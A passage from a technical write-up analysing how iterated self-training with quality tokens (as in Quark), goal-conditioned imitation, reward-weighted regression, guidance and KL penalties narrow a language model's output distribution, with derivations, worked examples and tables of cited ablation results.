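The factor is always above 1, so each slice lies inside the previous one, as the derivation requires. The table compares the two kinds of pool for $K = 5$. Its last row corresponds to the 16 explorations in Quark's toxicity run.

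| Rounds | Fresh pool: fraction of $p_0$ | KL, nats | Growing pool: fraction of $p_0$ | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1.61 | 1/5 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 1/25 | 3.22 | 1/15 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 1/125 | 4.83 | 1/35 | 3.56 |
| 4 | 1/625 | 6.44 | 1/70 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 1/3,125 | 8.05 | 1/126 | 4.84 |
| 10 | 1/9,765,625 | 16.09 | 1/1,001 | 6.91 |
| 16 | 1/152,587,890,625 | 25.75 | 1/4,845 | 8.49 |

For large $t$, $a_t$ is close to $t^{K-1}/(K-1)!$, so the growing pool narrows polynomially, while the fresh pool narrows exponentially. Both loops move toward the best-scoring outputs that $p_0$ can produce, but the growing pool needs 122 rounds to become as narrow as the fresh pool is after ten.

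Old samples slow the loop by filling the lower bins. Few of them score high enough for $c^+$, so a larger share of recent samples receives it. In round 10, 71% of the latest batch earns this label, compared with 20% in a fresh pool. Most old samples in Quark train the model's behaviour under tokens other than $c^+$, whereas in the loop that Ferbach and colleagues study, the next model learns to imitate directly the reference samples added in every round.

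The narrowing is polynomial only if the pool keeps every sample. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) describes a variant of Quark that discards samples after a limited lifetime to avoid overtraining on old data. The variant scores individual tokens, but the same pool rule would work equally well with whole outputs. If samples last for $m$ rounds, the average in the recursion covers only the latest $m$ batches, and the narrowing becomes exponential again. With $K = 5$ and $m = 5$, each inverse fraction from round 5 onward is the sum of the previous five, so it nearly doubles every round. After ten rounds, the model covers 1/3,776 of $p_0$.

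The first pool can also contain text from elsewhere. *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023), which builds on Quark to train models that explain their answers, lets the trainer start the pool with reference examples. The fractions then refer to this first pool instead of $p_0$. They also depend on the first pool's size. If it is ten times as large as each later batch, the model covers 1/15 of the first pool after five rounds, compared with 1/126 if they are the same size.

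### If the fit is not exact

A real network won't reproduce the top slice perfectly, but a much weaker assumption is enough to keep the bar from falling. Take a fresh pool from $p_t$, let $A$ be the set of outputs in its top $1/K$, and let $\pi$ be $p_t$ restricted to $A$ and rescaled. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_t) = \ln K$. For any retrained model $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid A)\big) - \ln q(A) \;\ge\; -\ln q(A)$$

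If $q$ fits the $c^+$ examples at least as well as $p_t$ did, then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) \le \ln K$. It follows that $q(A) \ge 1/K$, so at least $1/K$ of the next batch reaches the old bar. If the fit improves by $\Delta$ nats, at least $e^{\Delta}/K$ of the batch does. With an exact fit, $\Delta = \ln K$ and the whole batch reaches the old bar.

*Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (2012) proves that maximum-likelihood updates within a restricted family of distributions improve the quantile, assuming unlimited samples. *A divergence-based condition to ensure quantile improvement in black-box global optimization* (2024) uses the decrease in divergence to measure how much the quantile improves.

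Limited samples are a harder problem. With 1,000 samples per round and $K = 5$, a learner that only tabulates its fresh pool for one prompt would have only one output left after five rounds. To continue past that point, the network has to generalise beyond its samples.

### Tied scores

Many scorers give only a few distinct scores, and a correctness test may give just two. According to *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*, when outputs are discrete, the quantile moves in jumps and may not improve at every step. The loop can also stop completely.

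This example uses the three outputs from the previous section, with original probabilities of 0.90 for U, 0.09 for V and 0.01 for W, but the scorer now always ranks W above V and V above U. With $K = 5$, the top fifth of the first pool contains all the Ws, all the Vs and enough Us to fill it. W makes up 1% of the pool, so it makes up 5% of the top fifth. With a fresh pool each round, W's share of the model's outputs rises to 5%, 25% and then 100%. With a growing pool, it rises to 5%, 15%, 35% and 70% before reaching 100% in round 5. Until then, W's share is its original 1% multiplied by the inverse fractions from the table.

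Once more than $1/K$ of the pool has the top score, those samples fill the top bin. The retrained model then produces only top-scoring samples under $c^+$, and further ranking has no effect as long as ties are broken at random. If $s$ is the share of $p_0$ with the top score, the loop stops in the first round where $a_t \ge 1/s$, at a divergence of $-\ln s$. The model's distribution is then $p_0$ restricted to its top-scoring outputs, which is also the distribution that Ferbach and colleagues' loop converges to.

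For a pass-or-fail scorer, fixed labels reach this point in one round. Quantile labels need more rounds if successes are rare, because the top bin always contains a fifth of the pool. If only 1% of the pool passes, 95% of the $c^+$ examples in the first round are failures.

Ties also need careful handling in code. Ollivier and colleagues average over all rankings of tied samples, so that equal scores get equal weight. A program that leaves tied samples in their stored order would give them different tokens according to their age or prompt, and the model could learn these accidental patterns.

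### Ranking across prompts

Quark ranks the samples from all prompts together, so the same score threshold applies to every prompt. If the model fits the data exactly, its distribution for each prompt is $p_0$ restricted to samples that score above this threshold. These samples may hold much of $p_0$'s probability for one prompt and very little for another.

Suppose that half the prompts are harmless, with scores uniform between 0.5 and 1 under $p_0$, and half are inflammatory, with scores uniform between 0 and 0.9. With $K = 5$, the threshold for the best label is 0.836 in round 1, so 33% of continuations of harmless prompts and 7% of continuations of inflammatory prompts get this label. In round 2, the threshold rises to 0.934 with a fresh pool, or 0.901 with a growing one. Both are above 0.9, so no continuation of an inflammatory prompt can get the best label.

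The trainer still requests $c^+$ for these prompts, but the pool no longer contains any $c^+$ examples for them, so the Bayes formula gives zero divided by zero. The model's output then depends on how it generalises from other prompts, what its weights retain from earlier rounds, and the penalty for moving away from $p_0$.

Quark relies on generalisation across prompts even for prompts that stay in the top bin. It samples one continuation per prompt in each exploration, so after 16 explorations a prompt has about 17 samples in the pool. The model can't learn to produce the top 1/4,845 of a prompt's possible continuations from those 17 samples alone, so if it does produce them, it must have learned from other prompts what high-scoring text looks like.

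Lu and colleagues have evidence that such learning carries over, since they test on prompts outside the training set. But the main test prompts in the toxicity task are non-toxic, so we can learn little from them about the inflammatory prompts most likely to drop out of the top bin. The sentiment task includes harder cases. After training toward positive text, the model continued neutral prompts positively 95% of the time and negative prompts 47% of the time. The original model almost never continued negative prompts positively, so the trained model had learned something about the difficult prompts too. The gap between neutral and negative prompts would probably exist under any method of ranking.

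Dong and colleagues mainly rank responses to the same prompt. Their reward model was trained on pairs of responses to one prompt, with a loss that depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt would leave that loss unchanged, so comparing rewards across prompts is meaningless. Such a constant does not affect the ranking within a prompt. Dong and colleagues still consider ranking across prompts more sample-efficient where the scores are comparable, because it needs only one response per prompt. Toxicity scores are meant to be comparable across prompts, but the best achievable score still varies with the prompt.

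*Quantile Advantage Estimation*, by Wu, Huang and colleagues, describes a reinforcement learning method that compares a response's reward with a quantile of the rewards for the same prompt, instead of the mean. Training then reinforces the rare successes on hard prompts and targets the remaining failures on easy ones. Assigning quantile tokens within each prompt would likewise ensure that every prompt kept some $c^+$ examples, but this would require drawing several samples per prompt.

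### Evidence from Quark's ablations

Lu and colleagues changed individual settings in the toxicity task, and three of their experiments are relevant to these predictions. In the first, they varied the number of quantiles. Using more quantiles lowered toxicity, slightly worsened language quality and moved the model further from the original. The growing-pool formula predicts this direction. After 16 rounds, the model would cover 1/153 of $p_0$ with three quantiles, 1/4,845 with five and 1/735,471 with nine. But even in a single round, the top ninth of a pool has better scores than the top third, which is the reason Lu and colleagues give. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of repeated narrowing from that of a stricter first selection.

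They also varied how often the model explored, while keeping the total number of gradient steps fixed. More frequent exploration lowered toxicity, even though it left fewer steps for each round. This supports the idea that repeatedly raising the threshold helps, since the formula gives 1/70 after four rounds and 1/4,845 after 16. But part of the gain may come from having more data.

Diversity rose with more exploration. This is consistent with the model being confined to an ever smaller slice of $p_0$, because the diversity measure is too coarse to detect such narrowing. It counts distinct word sequences relative to the length of the text, and even a thousandth of all the continuations a language model can write is an enormous number of texts with varied wording.

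Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to a larger version of GPT-2, first fell and then rose as exploration became more frequent. Lu and colleagues suspect that a larger pool first reduced overfitting, and that pursuing lower toxicity later made the text somewhat less fluent. The derivations don't cover the first effect, because the exact-fit assumption excludes overfitting. Perplexity also doesn't measure the divergence from $p_0$. A model that always repeated the same fluent sentence would have low perplexity but be very far from $p_0$.

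In the third experiment, toxicity fell steadily in every quantile during training, and at each point the better quantiles were less toxic than the worse ones. This is expected when labels are relative and the pool grows, because new batches push the original samples down the ranking and raise the scores in the lower bins too. Fixed labels would have kept each token tied to the same range of scores. Part of the improvement could also have come from training on milder text, if that made the network's output less toxic under every token.

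None of these experiments can distinguish polynomial from exponential narrowing. Lu and colleagues did not compare a growing pool with a fresh one, their runs included a KL penalty, and they used too few random seeds to calculate confidence intervals. A toxicity score also doesn't show how a text ranks among the original model's continuations of the same prompt. One could measure this by drawing 50,000 continuations of a few prompts from $p_0$ and counting how many score at least as well as the trained model's worst. If the growing-pool formula held for each prompt, the count after 16 rounds would be about ten.

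## Which token is requested, and how strongly

Besides always requesting $c^+$, a trainer could request tokens at random, practise several tokens in fixed proportions, or push the model further toward $c^+$ than ordinary conditioning does. The exact-fit algebra covers all of these choices.

### The update for any mixture of requests

Suppose that the trainer requests each token $c$ for a share $w(c)$ of the samples. Let $P(c \mid y)$ be the probability that the scorer gives output $y$ the label $c$, so that $L(y) = P(c^+ \mid y)$, and let $P_t(c)$ be the share of label $c$ in the current pool. After retraining, the model writes $y$ under token $c$ with probability $\mu_t(y) P(c \mid y) / P_t(c)$. With a fresh pool, no penalty and a single prompt, the next pool mixes these distributions in the requested proportions:

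$$\mu_{t+1}(y) = \mu_t(y) \sum_c w(c)\, \frac{P(c \mid y)}{P_t(c)}$$

An output becomes more probable if the scorer tends to give it labels that the trainer requests more often than they occur in the pool. If the trainer requests only $c^+$, the sum reduces to $L(y)/Z_t$, which is the update for fixed labels. If the trainer requests each token as often as it occurs in the pool, so that $w(c) = P_t(c)$, the sum is $\sum_c P(c \mid y) = 1$ and the distribution does not change.

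With only two labels, the formula becomes easier to read. Let $w$ be the share of requests for $c^+$ and $A_t$ the share of the pool that earned it. The factor that multiplies $\mu_t(y)$ is then

$$1 + \frac{(w - A_t)\,(L(y) - A_t)}{A_t (1 - A_t)}$$

Better-than-average outputs gain share only while $w$, the rate at which the trainer requests the best token, exceeds $A_t$, the rate at which the pool's outputs receive it. If $w$ is below $A_t$, the loop makes the pool worse. Approval moves toward $w$ and never overshoots, because each round multiplies the remaining gap by $1 - \mathrm{Var}_{\mu_t}[L]/(A_t(1 - A_t))$, which lies between 0 and 1.

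In the earlier example with outputs U, V and W, a trainer who splits requests evenly between the two tokens raises approval from 0.153 to 0.449 in five rounds and 0.494 in ten. Approval then settles at 0.5, with about 31% U, 51% V and 18% W. Requests for the worse token keep U in the pool, whereas always requesting $c^+$ removes it almost entirely.

For any number of fixed labels, the frequencies in the pool move toward the requested ones. The ratio $P_{t+1}(c)/P_t(c)$ is the average of $\mu_{t+1}(y)/\mu_t(y)$ over the outputs that the model writes under $c$. The log of an average is at least the average of the logs, so

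$$\sum_c w(c) \ln \frac{P_{t+1}(c)}{P_t(c)} \;\ge\; \sum_y \mu_{t+1}(y) \ln \frac{\mu_{t+1}(y)}{\mu_t(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(\mu_{t+1} \,\|\, \mu_t)$$

The left side is the amount by which $\mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, P_t)$ falls in one round. This update is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm for mixture weights. Its objective is concave, so if $p_0$ gives every output positive probability, the label frequencies come as close to $w$ as any distribution over outputs allows. If labels are deterministic and $p_0$ gives every requested label positive probability, the label frequencies match $w$ after one round and later rounds change nothing.

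With quantile labels, ranking instead holds every label's share at $1/K$. Uniformly random requests match these shares, so the loop stays at $p_0$. A growing pool doesn't change this, since each new batch has the same distribution as the pool. No other fixed mixture of requests ever matches these shares.

Suppose $K = 5$ and the trainer requests the best token, $c^+$, half the time and the other four equally often. With continuous scores and a fresh pool, the best 1% of $p_0$'s outputs all get the best label at first, so each round multiplies their share by $5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$. They make up 39% of the pool after four rounds. Growth then slows because some of them fall into lower bins, but their share still reaches 62% after five rounds and 76% after six. Requesting $c^+$ only part of the time under quantile labels therefore leads toward the same top-scoring outputs as always requesting it,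 but more slowly, whereas under fixed labels it leads to a compromise.

### Random tokens in Quark

The formula implies that two of the exploration methods Lu and colleagues compared in their toxicity task should give nearly the same result. In one, the trainer requests random tokens, so the pool keeps the distribution $p_0$. In the other, all the samples come from $p_0$, so the pool has that distribution by construction. In both cases, requesting the best token at test time should give roughly the top fifth of $p_0$.

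The table shows average maximum toxicity, which is the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt, averaged over the prompts. The diversity figures are for three-token sequences.

| Source of new samples | Quantiles used in training | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, best token | All | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.83 |
| Current model, random tokens | All | 0.286 | 12.40 | 0.84 |
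| $p_0$ | All | 0.291 | 12.53 | 0.80 |
| Current model, best token | Best only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.66 |
| Current model, no token | Best only | 0.263 | 14.19 | 0.77 |

The results for random tokens and for $p_0$ differ by only 0.005, and both are far from the 0.194 that Quark reached by requesting the best token. Lu and colleagues attribute the poor result to uniform exploration, which is less likely to find better samples to add to the pool. A stronger reason, from the algebra, is that the gains from requesting good tokens cancel the losses from requesting bad ones on average. But without confidence intervals, the near-equality could be partly luck, and the runs also included a penalty that pulls toward $p_0$.

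The random-token model still learned a good deal. The original GPT-2 had an average maximum toxicity of 0.527 on the test prompts, but the ablations used validation prompts. If the two sets are comparable, conditioning on the best token accounts for most of the total reduction in toxicity, even when the pool never improves.

The exact-fit assumption predicts the last two rows less well, because it implies that dropping the samples with worse labels changes nothing. But training on the best quantile alone lowered toxicity much further, raised perplexity by more than 70% and reduced diversity. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted the top quantile. If the runs were equally long, that model also trained on five times as many $c^+$ examples.

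Removing the token as well gave a toxicity of 0.263, compared with 0.115 when it was kept. Under exact fit, removing it should again make no difference, because a token that accompanies every training example carries no information. The difference must therefore come from how the network trains, but the ablations don't isolate the cause.

### When a model has to practise several goals

Some models are meant to follow many different requests, such as one that directs a robot to any place on a map. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues studied whether relabelling and imitation improve such models in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022). They analysed outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning, in which the trainer labels each recorded action with an outcome that followed it and trains the model to imitate the action given that outcome. The outcome has the same role as the quality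 token.

They break each round into an averaging step and an improvement step. Write $\pi_t(a \mid s, e)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the trainer has requested outcome $e$, and $P(e \mid s)$ for the share of visits to $s$ on which $e$ was the request. Then

$$\bar\pi_t(a \mid s) = \sum_e \pi_t(a \mid s, e)\, P(e \mid s), \qquad \pi_{t+1}(a \mid s, e) \propto \bar\pi_t(a \mid s)\, Q(s, a, e)$$

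The averaging step pools all the recorded behaviour, whatever goal the agent was pursuing. The improvement step reweights the pooled actions by their Q-values. A Q-value is the expected future reward after an action, with later rewards counting for less. Their Proposition 3.1 shows that the frequency with which outcome $e$ follows an action in the relabelled data equals the Q-value for the goal of reaching $e$. For a language model with a single prompt, the action is the whole output, $Q$ is $P(c \mid y)$, and the two steps together give the general update above.

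Proposition 3.2 states that the new policy for a task earns at least as much reward on that task as the averaged policy does. The proof uses the fact that the average of a square is at least the square of the average. But the averaged policy is a low standard, because the model may already have been much better at the task before the round than the average of everything it practised.

Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has one state, two equally frequent tasks, and actions along a line. Each task starts with its own distribution over actions. Averaging mixes the two distributions, and reweighting by the task rewards only partly separates them again. The final policies receive about 13% less reward than the initial ones.

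The same thing can happen with two outputs and two tokens. Suppose the scorer labels A as $c_1$ 60% of the time and as $c_2$ otherwise, and does the reverse for B. The model starts out optimal, always writing A under $c_1$ and B under $c_2$, so each request succeeds 60% of the time. If the trainer requests both tokens equally often, the pool is half A and half B. The retrained model writes A under $c_1$ only 60% of the time, and its success rate falls to $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$, also a relative loss of 13%. Further rounds don't change this rate, because the pool remains evenly split.

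Counterexamples of this kind show that the trained policy need not be optimal (Proposition 3.3), that it can be worse at a task than the policy that collected the data (Proposition 3.4), and that the chance of success can fall with every round of training (Proposition 3.5). Larger networks and more data don't help, because these results already assume a perfect fit to unlimited data.

The averaging does harm where tasks pass through the same state but need different actions there. If the tasks need similar actions, pooling gives each one more data, and if they take the agent to entirely different states, there is nothing to average. Quality tokens are an extreme case of overlap because every token shares the same prompts.

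In a test with three actions and three tasks, repeated rounds of training found the best policy for one task but left performance on the other two worse than at the start. In a two-dimensional navigation problem, the experimenters requested one goal nine times as often as the other. The method learned a nearly optimal route to the frequent goal but not to the rare one, because actions that led to the frequent goal dominated the pool.

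Their correction removes the averaging step. The trainer fits a second model to the same pool without any outcome labels and samples from

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s, e) \propto \pi_t(a \mid s, e)\, \frac{q(a \mid s, e)}{q(a \mid s)}$$

where $q(a \mid s, e)$ is the newly trained conditional model and $q(a \mid s)$ the unconditional one. The ratio of the two is proportional to the Q-value, so the update now improves each task's own previous policy instead of the average. In the two-output example, the model would go on writing A under $c_1$. To sample from the corrected policy, the program draws several actions from the old policy and picks one with probability proportional to the ratio.

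For tasks with several steps, the convergence proof needs another change. What happens after an action depends on the request the agent was following, so data from one task can misrepresent the Q-values of another. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore reuse a trajectory for a different task only if the two policies would have produced it with nearly equal probability, within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If future rewards are discounted by $\gamma$ per step, the final policy is within $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the optimum. This problem doesn't arise when each episode is a single output, because the scorer's label depends only on that output.

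The correction produced a median improvement of only 3% on an existing set of goal-reaching tasks. The median improvement was 149% when the experimenters collected data with mostly poor actions, and 62% when they skewed the choice of goals. The convergence guarantee doesn't cover these experiments because they dropped the tolerance rule. The results still support the diagnosis, since the gains were largest where averaging should do the most harm.

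### Requesting only success gives reward-weighted regression

A trainer who wants only one outcome can avoid the averaging problem by requesting nothing else. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the loop is then equivalent to reward-weighted regression, an older reinforcement learning method that imitates the model's own actions in proportion to their reward. For single outputs with two labels, the proof takes one line. The expected log-likelihood of the relabelled pool is

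$$\sum_y \mu_t(y) \Big[ L(y) \ln q(y \mid c^+) + (1 - L(y)) \ln q(y \mid c^-) \Big]$$

where $c^-$ is the label for failure. The second term affects only what the model writes under $c^-$, which the trainer never requests. The first term is the log-likelihood of each output weighted by $L(y)$, which is the objective of reward-weighted regression with $L$ as the reward. The separation requires that the two tokens not compete for the same weights. Quark's ablations suggest that they do interact in a real network, since dropping the worse quantiles changed the model's fluency.

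Giving samples a label that the trainer never requests is therefore a way to discard them. Eysenbach and colleagues tested how much to discard on a one-dimensional grid, where they trained policies to move far left or far right. Counting only the outermost positions as successes gave better policies when data were plentiful and worse ones when data were scarce. Stricter labels select better examples but leave fewer of them, and a trainer faces the same trade-off when setting a threshold for $c^+$.

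Researchers had long known that reward-weighted regression improves a policy steadily, but not whether it reaches the best one. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that it does under certain conditions. Their exact update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_t(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi_t}(s, a)}{V^{\pi_t}(s)}$$

where $V^{\pi_t}(s)$ is the average Q-value of the policy's own actions in state $s$. If the episode consists of a single output, $Q$ is $L$, $V$ is the approval rate, and this is the fixed-label loop again. With several steps, the Q-values themselves change as the policy improves, so raising a fixed $L$ to a power no longer describes the whole run.

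The value of every state rises or stays the same in each round, and it rises strictly wherever the Q-values of the sampled actions vary. Because rewards are bounded, the values converge. It remains to show that the policy concentrates on the best actions under the limiting Q-values and that these Q-values are optimal. If several actions tie for best, the policy may keep shifting probability among them, whereas tied outputs in the single-output loop keep their original proportions.

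The proof requires the sets of states and actions to be compact (closed and bounded), and the rewards and transition probabilities to vary continuously with the state and action. Rewards must be strictly positive, and the trainer may rescale them only linearly, because some nonlinear transformations change which policy is optimal. For finite sets of states and actions, Štrupl and colleagues also prove R-linear convergence, meaning that a bound on the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

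The proof also doesn't cover function approximation, so it doesn't apply to a network that can't represent the exact update. Štrupl and colleagues point out that errors in such a network matter more in states that the policy visits often and where it earns more. For a language model, easy prompts therefore dominate training under $c^+$. If the model earns the best label 90% of the time on one prompt and 10% on another, the first prompt supplies nine times as many $c^+$ examples from the same number of samples.

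### Requesting the best token more strongly

After one round, the trainer has a model of what $c^+$ outputs look like and a model of outputs in general. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $p(y \mid c^+)/p_0(y)$ is $L(y)$ divided by a constant. Raising this ratio to a power $g$ gives

$$p_g(y) \propto p_0(y) \left( \frac{p(y \mid c^+)}{p_0(y)} \right)^g \propto p_0(y)\, L(y)^g$$

The fixed-label loop reaches this distribution after $g$ rounds, but guidance needs only one round of training. Guidance comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Setting $g = 0$ gives $p_0$, and setting $g = 1$ is the same as an ordinary request for $c^+$.

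For single outputs, stronger guidance never lowers expected approval. The derivative of expected approval with respect to $g$ is $\mathrm{Cov}_{p_g}(L, \ln L)$, which can't be negative because $\ln L$ increases with $L$.

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove a more general result for tasks with several steps. They multiply a reference policy by a function of each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. If the function is bounded, non-negative and never decreasing, the new policy earns at least as much as the reference policy. Raising the function to any power $g \ge 0$ preserves these properties. But the theorem doesn't show that a higher $g$ is better than a lower one, because the advantages are measured with the agent following the reference policy afterwards.

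A single network learns both the conditional and the unconditional distribution because the label is hidden in 10% of the training examples. At each generation step, the unconditional and conditional predictions are combined with weights $1 - g$ and $g$, so setting $g > 1$ extrapolates beyond the conditional model. The trainer can adjust $g$ after training, whereas a method such as advantage-weighted regression, which weights the training examples by advantage, needs a new training run for each setting.

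The clearest test covers 24 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks in which the model learns from recorded data to reach goals. The mean success rate was higher with $g = 3$ than with $g = 1$, which is ordinary goal-conditioned imitation, on 17 tasks, lower on three and equal on four. It rose from 4% to 30% in the largest point-maze but fell from 46% to 41% in a maze with teleporters. Success generally increased with $g$ but sometimes declined once $g$ passed a certain value, probably because, as Frans and colleagues suggest, the policy had moved too far from the data.

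In another set of 17 tasks, an action counted as good if its estimated advantage was at least zero. Guidance had the highest or joint-highest mean success on 13 of them. Because the labels were deterministic, the guidance strength $g$ should have made no difference under an exact fit, but performance still varied with it. If the network learned a smooth boundary between good and bad actions, guidance could push samples further to the good side, which would explain the variation.

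### Why guidance and further rounds give different results

Guidance and iterated training share a target only when the labels are fixed. With quantile labels, continuous scores and an exact fit, guidance with any positive $g$ gives the same top $1/K$ of $p_0$. A second round of training would narrow that slice, but guidance can't, because the first set of labels contains no information about the order within it.

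The formula for $p_g$ applies to complete outputs, but language-model samplers normally apply guidance to one next-token distribution at a time. Suppose that an output can start with *a* or *b*, each with probability 0.5. Every output that starts with *a* has a label likelihood of 0.5. Half of those that start with *b* have a likelihood of 0.9 and half have 0.1, so their average is also 0.5. Requesting $c^+$ therefore doesn't change the probabilities of the first token, and token-by-token guidance leaves them at 50–50 for every $g$.

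The correct distribution for $g = 2$ starts with *b* 62% of the time, because squaring the likelihoods favours a first token that has a chance of a very good continuation. Its approval is 0.74, compared with 0.70 for token-by-token guidance. Two rounds of the loop would also reach 0.74, since retraining on complete outputs teaches the model that good ones often start with *b*. A program could get closer to the correct distribution by drawing several complete outputs under $c^+$ and choosing among them with weights $(p(y \mid c^+)/p_0(y))^{g-1}$, but it would have to generate more text.

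The methods also differ in where they get their information about $L$. Guidance relies on the network's estimate from the original samples and raises any error in it to the power $g$. Suppose that good answers make up 99.9% of $p_0$, with a label likelihood of 0.5, and an output X makes up the rest, with a likelihood of 0.1. If the first pool contains too few copies of X, the network may wrongly estimate X's likelihood as 1. Guidance with $g = 10$ then multiplies X's odds by $2^{10}$, and X makes up about half of the model's outputs.

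In the loop, the same mistake doubles X's odds in round 1, to about 1 in 500. The scorer then rates the new copies of X, and once the network has learned their true likelihood, each round cuts the odds to a fifth of their previous value. Further rounds therefore collect labels for outputs the model has started to produce, but they correct only the network's errors. If the scorer overrates X, both methods amplify the mistake.

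A trainer can combine guidance with repeated training by using guidance to generate each new pool. If the labels are fixed, the fit is exact and samples come from the correct distribution over whole outputs, each round multiplies the pool's distribution by $L^g$ instead of $L$, so $t$ rounds reach $p_0 L^{gt}$. The trainer has to use the current pool's distribution as the unconditional model, because using $p_0$ in later rounds would count the earlier rounds' gains again.

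*ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) tested a related combination on simulated robot arms. It guides sampling with a model that predicts the consequences of actions, not with quality tokens, but it also trains on the guided samples. It keeps only successful attempts and fine-tunes the policy on a mixture of these and earlier data.

| Task | Original policy | Guidance alone | After one round of fine-tuning | After two rounds |
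|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 49.2% | 50.1% | 60.1% | 62.4% |
| Square | 56.3% | 58.4% | 65.9% | 71.2% |
| Transport | 46.6% | 51.4% | 64.6% | 69.5% |
| Tool Hang | 3.1% | 3.8% | 15.9% | 24.0% |

Retraining helped far more than guidance alone on every task. Part of the gain comes from discarding failures, which is itself a form of selection. Guidance also contributed, because successful attempts made with it were better training data than the same number made without it. Lin and colleagues found that guidance worked better on the Transport task when they switched it off in situations far from the training data, where the predictive model was unreliable. They kept that model fixed across rounds and suspect that its growing mismatch with the improved policy limited the later gains.

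## Holding the loop near the original model

With fixed labels and no penalty, the loop eventually keeps only the top-rated outputs. Quark's penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$ with weight $\beta$, prevents this. It has nearly the same effect as adding samples from the original model to the training data in every round. Under the exact-fit assumption, we can calculate the distribution the loop converges to with this penalty.

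### The penalty as a mixture

Take all the $c^+$ examples in the pool that share a prompt and the same opening tokens. Let $D(v)$ be the share of these examples whose next token is $v$, and let $p_0(v)$ and $q(v)$ be the probabilities that the original model and the retrained model give that token. At this position, Quark's objective is

$$\sum_v D(v) \ln q(v) - \beta \sum_v p_0(v) \ln \frac{p_0(v)}{q(v)} = \sum_v \big[D(v) + \beta p_0(v)\big] \ln q(v) + \text{const}$$

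The constant doesn't depend on $q$. The rest is the log-likelihood of a dataset in which each token has weight $D(v) + \beta p_0(v)$, so the best $q$ is proportional to these weights. They add up to $1 + \beta$, which gives

$$q(v) = \frac{D(v) + \beta\, p_0(v)}{1 + \beta}$$

A trainer could get the same model without any penalty by drawing extra next tokens from $p_0$ until they made up $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the training data. That share is 1% for $\beta = 0.01$, 4.8% for $\beta = 0.05$, and 23% for $\beta = 0.3$, the highest weight in Lu and colleagues' hyperparameter search.

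### The anchored fixed point

Suppose now that each output is a single token, the labels are fixed, the pool is fresh and the trainer always requests $c^+$. Then $D$ is the Bayes update of the previous distribution, and one round gives

$$p_{t+1}(y) = \frac{1}{1+\beta}\left[\frac{p_t(y)\,L(y)}{Z_t} + \beta\, p_0(y)\right]$$

where $Z_t$ is the average of $L$ under $p_t$. Setting $p_{t+1} = p_t = p^*$ and solving for $p^*$ gives

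$$p^*(y) = \frac{\beta\, p_0(y)}{1 + \beta - L(y)/Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p^*(y)\, L(y)$$

Zhao and colleagues derive the same formula for a loop that mixes reference data with people's picks from very large groups of samples.

The formula limits how far the penalty can lower approval. The best output, with label likelihood $L_{\max}$, has positive probability under both $p_0$ and $p^*$, so its denominator must be positive too. Hence $Z > L_{\max}/(1+\beta)$, and with $\beta = 0.05$ approval stays within 4.8% of the highest possible value. The formula also limits how far any output's probability can fall. Since $L(y)/Z$ can't be negative, the denominator is at most $1 + \beta$, so $p^*(y) \ge \beta p_0(y)/(1+\beta)$, which is one twenty-first of the original probability when $\beta = 0.05$.

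Only one value of $Z$ satisfies the equations. As $Z$ rises from $L_{\max}/(1+\beta)$, the sum of $p^*(y)$ over $y$ falls continuously from infinity towards $\beta/(1+\beta)$, which is less than 1, so it equals 1 exactly once.

To see that the loop reaches this point, write the update as multiplication by a matrix, followed by rescaling:

$$p_{t+1} \propto M p_t, \qquad M_{yy'} = L(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y'] + \beta\, p_0(y)\, L(y')$$

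If every output has positive $p_0$ and positive $L$, all the entries of $M$ are positive. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, repeatedly multiplying by $M$ then leads to the same distribution from any starting point. Zhao and colleagues use an extension of this theorem to cover continuous outputs, provided the label likelihood is bounded away from zero. If the best rating has probability zero under the reference distribution, they also require the share of reference data to exceed a threshold.

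In the running example, $p_0$ is (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and $L$ is (0.1, 0.6, 0.9) for U, V and W. With $\beta = 0.05$, solving for $Z$ gives 0.858, so $p^*$ is about (0.048, 0.013, 0.939). Iterating the update from $p_0$ confirms this, with W's share rising to 6% after one round, 43% after five, 81% after ten and 94% after twenty. Near the end, each round reduces the remaining gap by about a third, much as it does without the penalty.

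The table shows the fixed point for several penalty weights. Its last row gives the optimum of reinforcement learning with reward $\ln L$ and a KL penalty of weight $\alpha = 0.05$.

| Setting | U | V | W | Approval | KL from $p_0$, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.987 | 0.891 | 4.48 |
| Loop, $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.048 | 0.013 | 0.939 | 0.858 | 4.10 |
| Loop, $\beta = 0.3$ | 0.234 | 0.062 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 2.66 |
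| Loop, $\beta = 2$ | 0.672 | 0.166 | 0.162 | 0.313 | 0.36 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.899 | 4.58 |

### Why the reinforcement learning penalty lets bad outputs go

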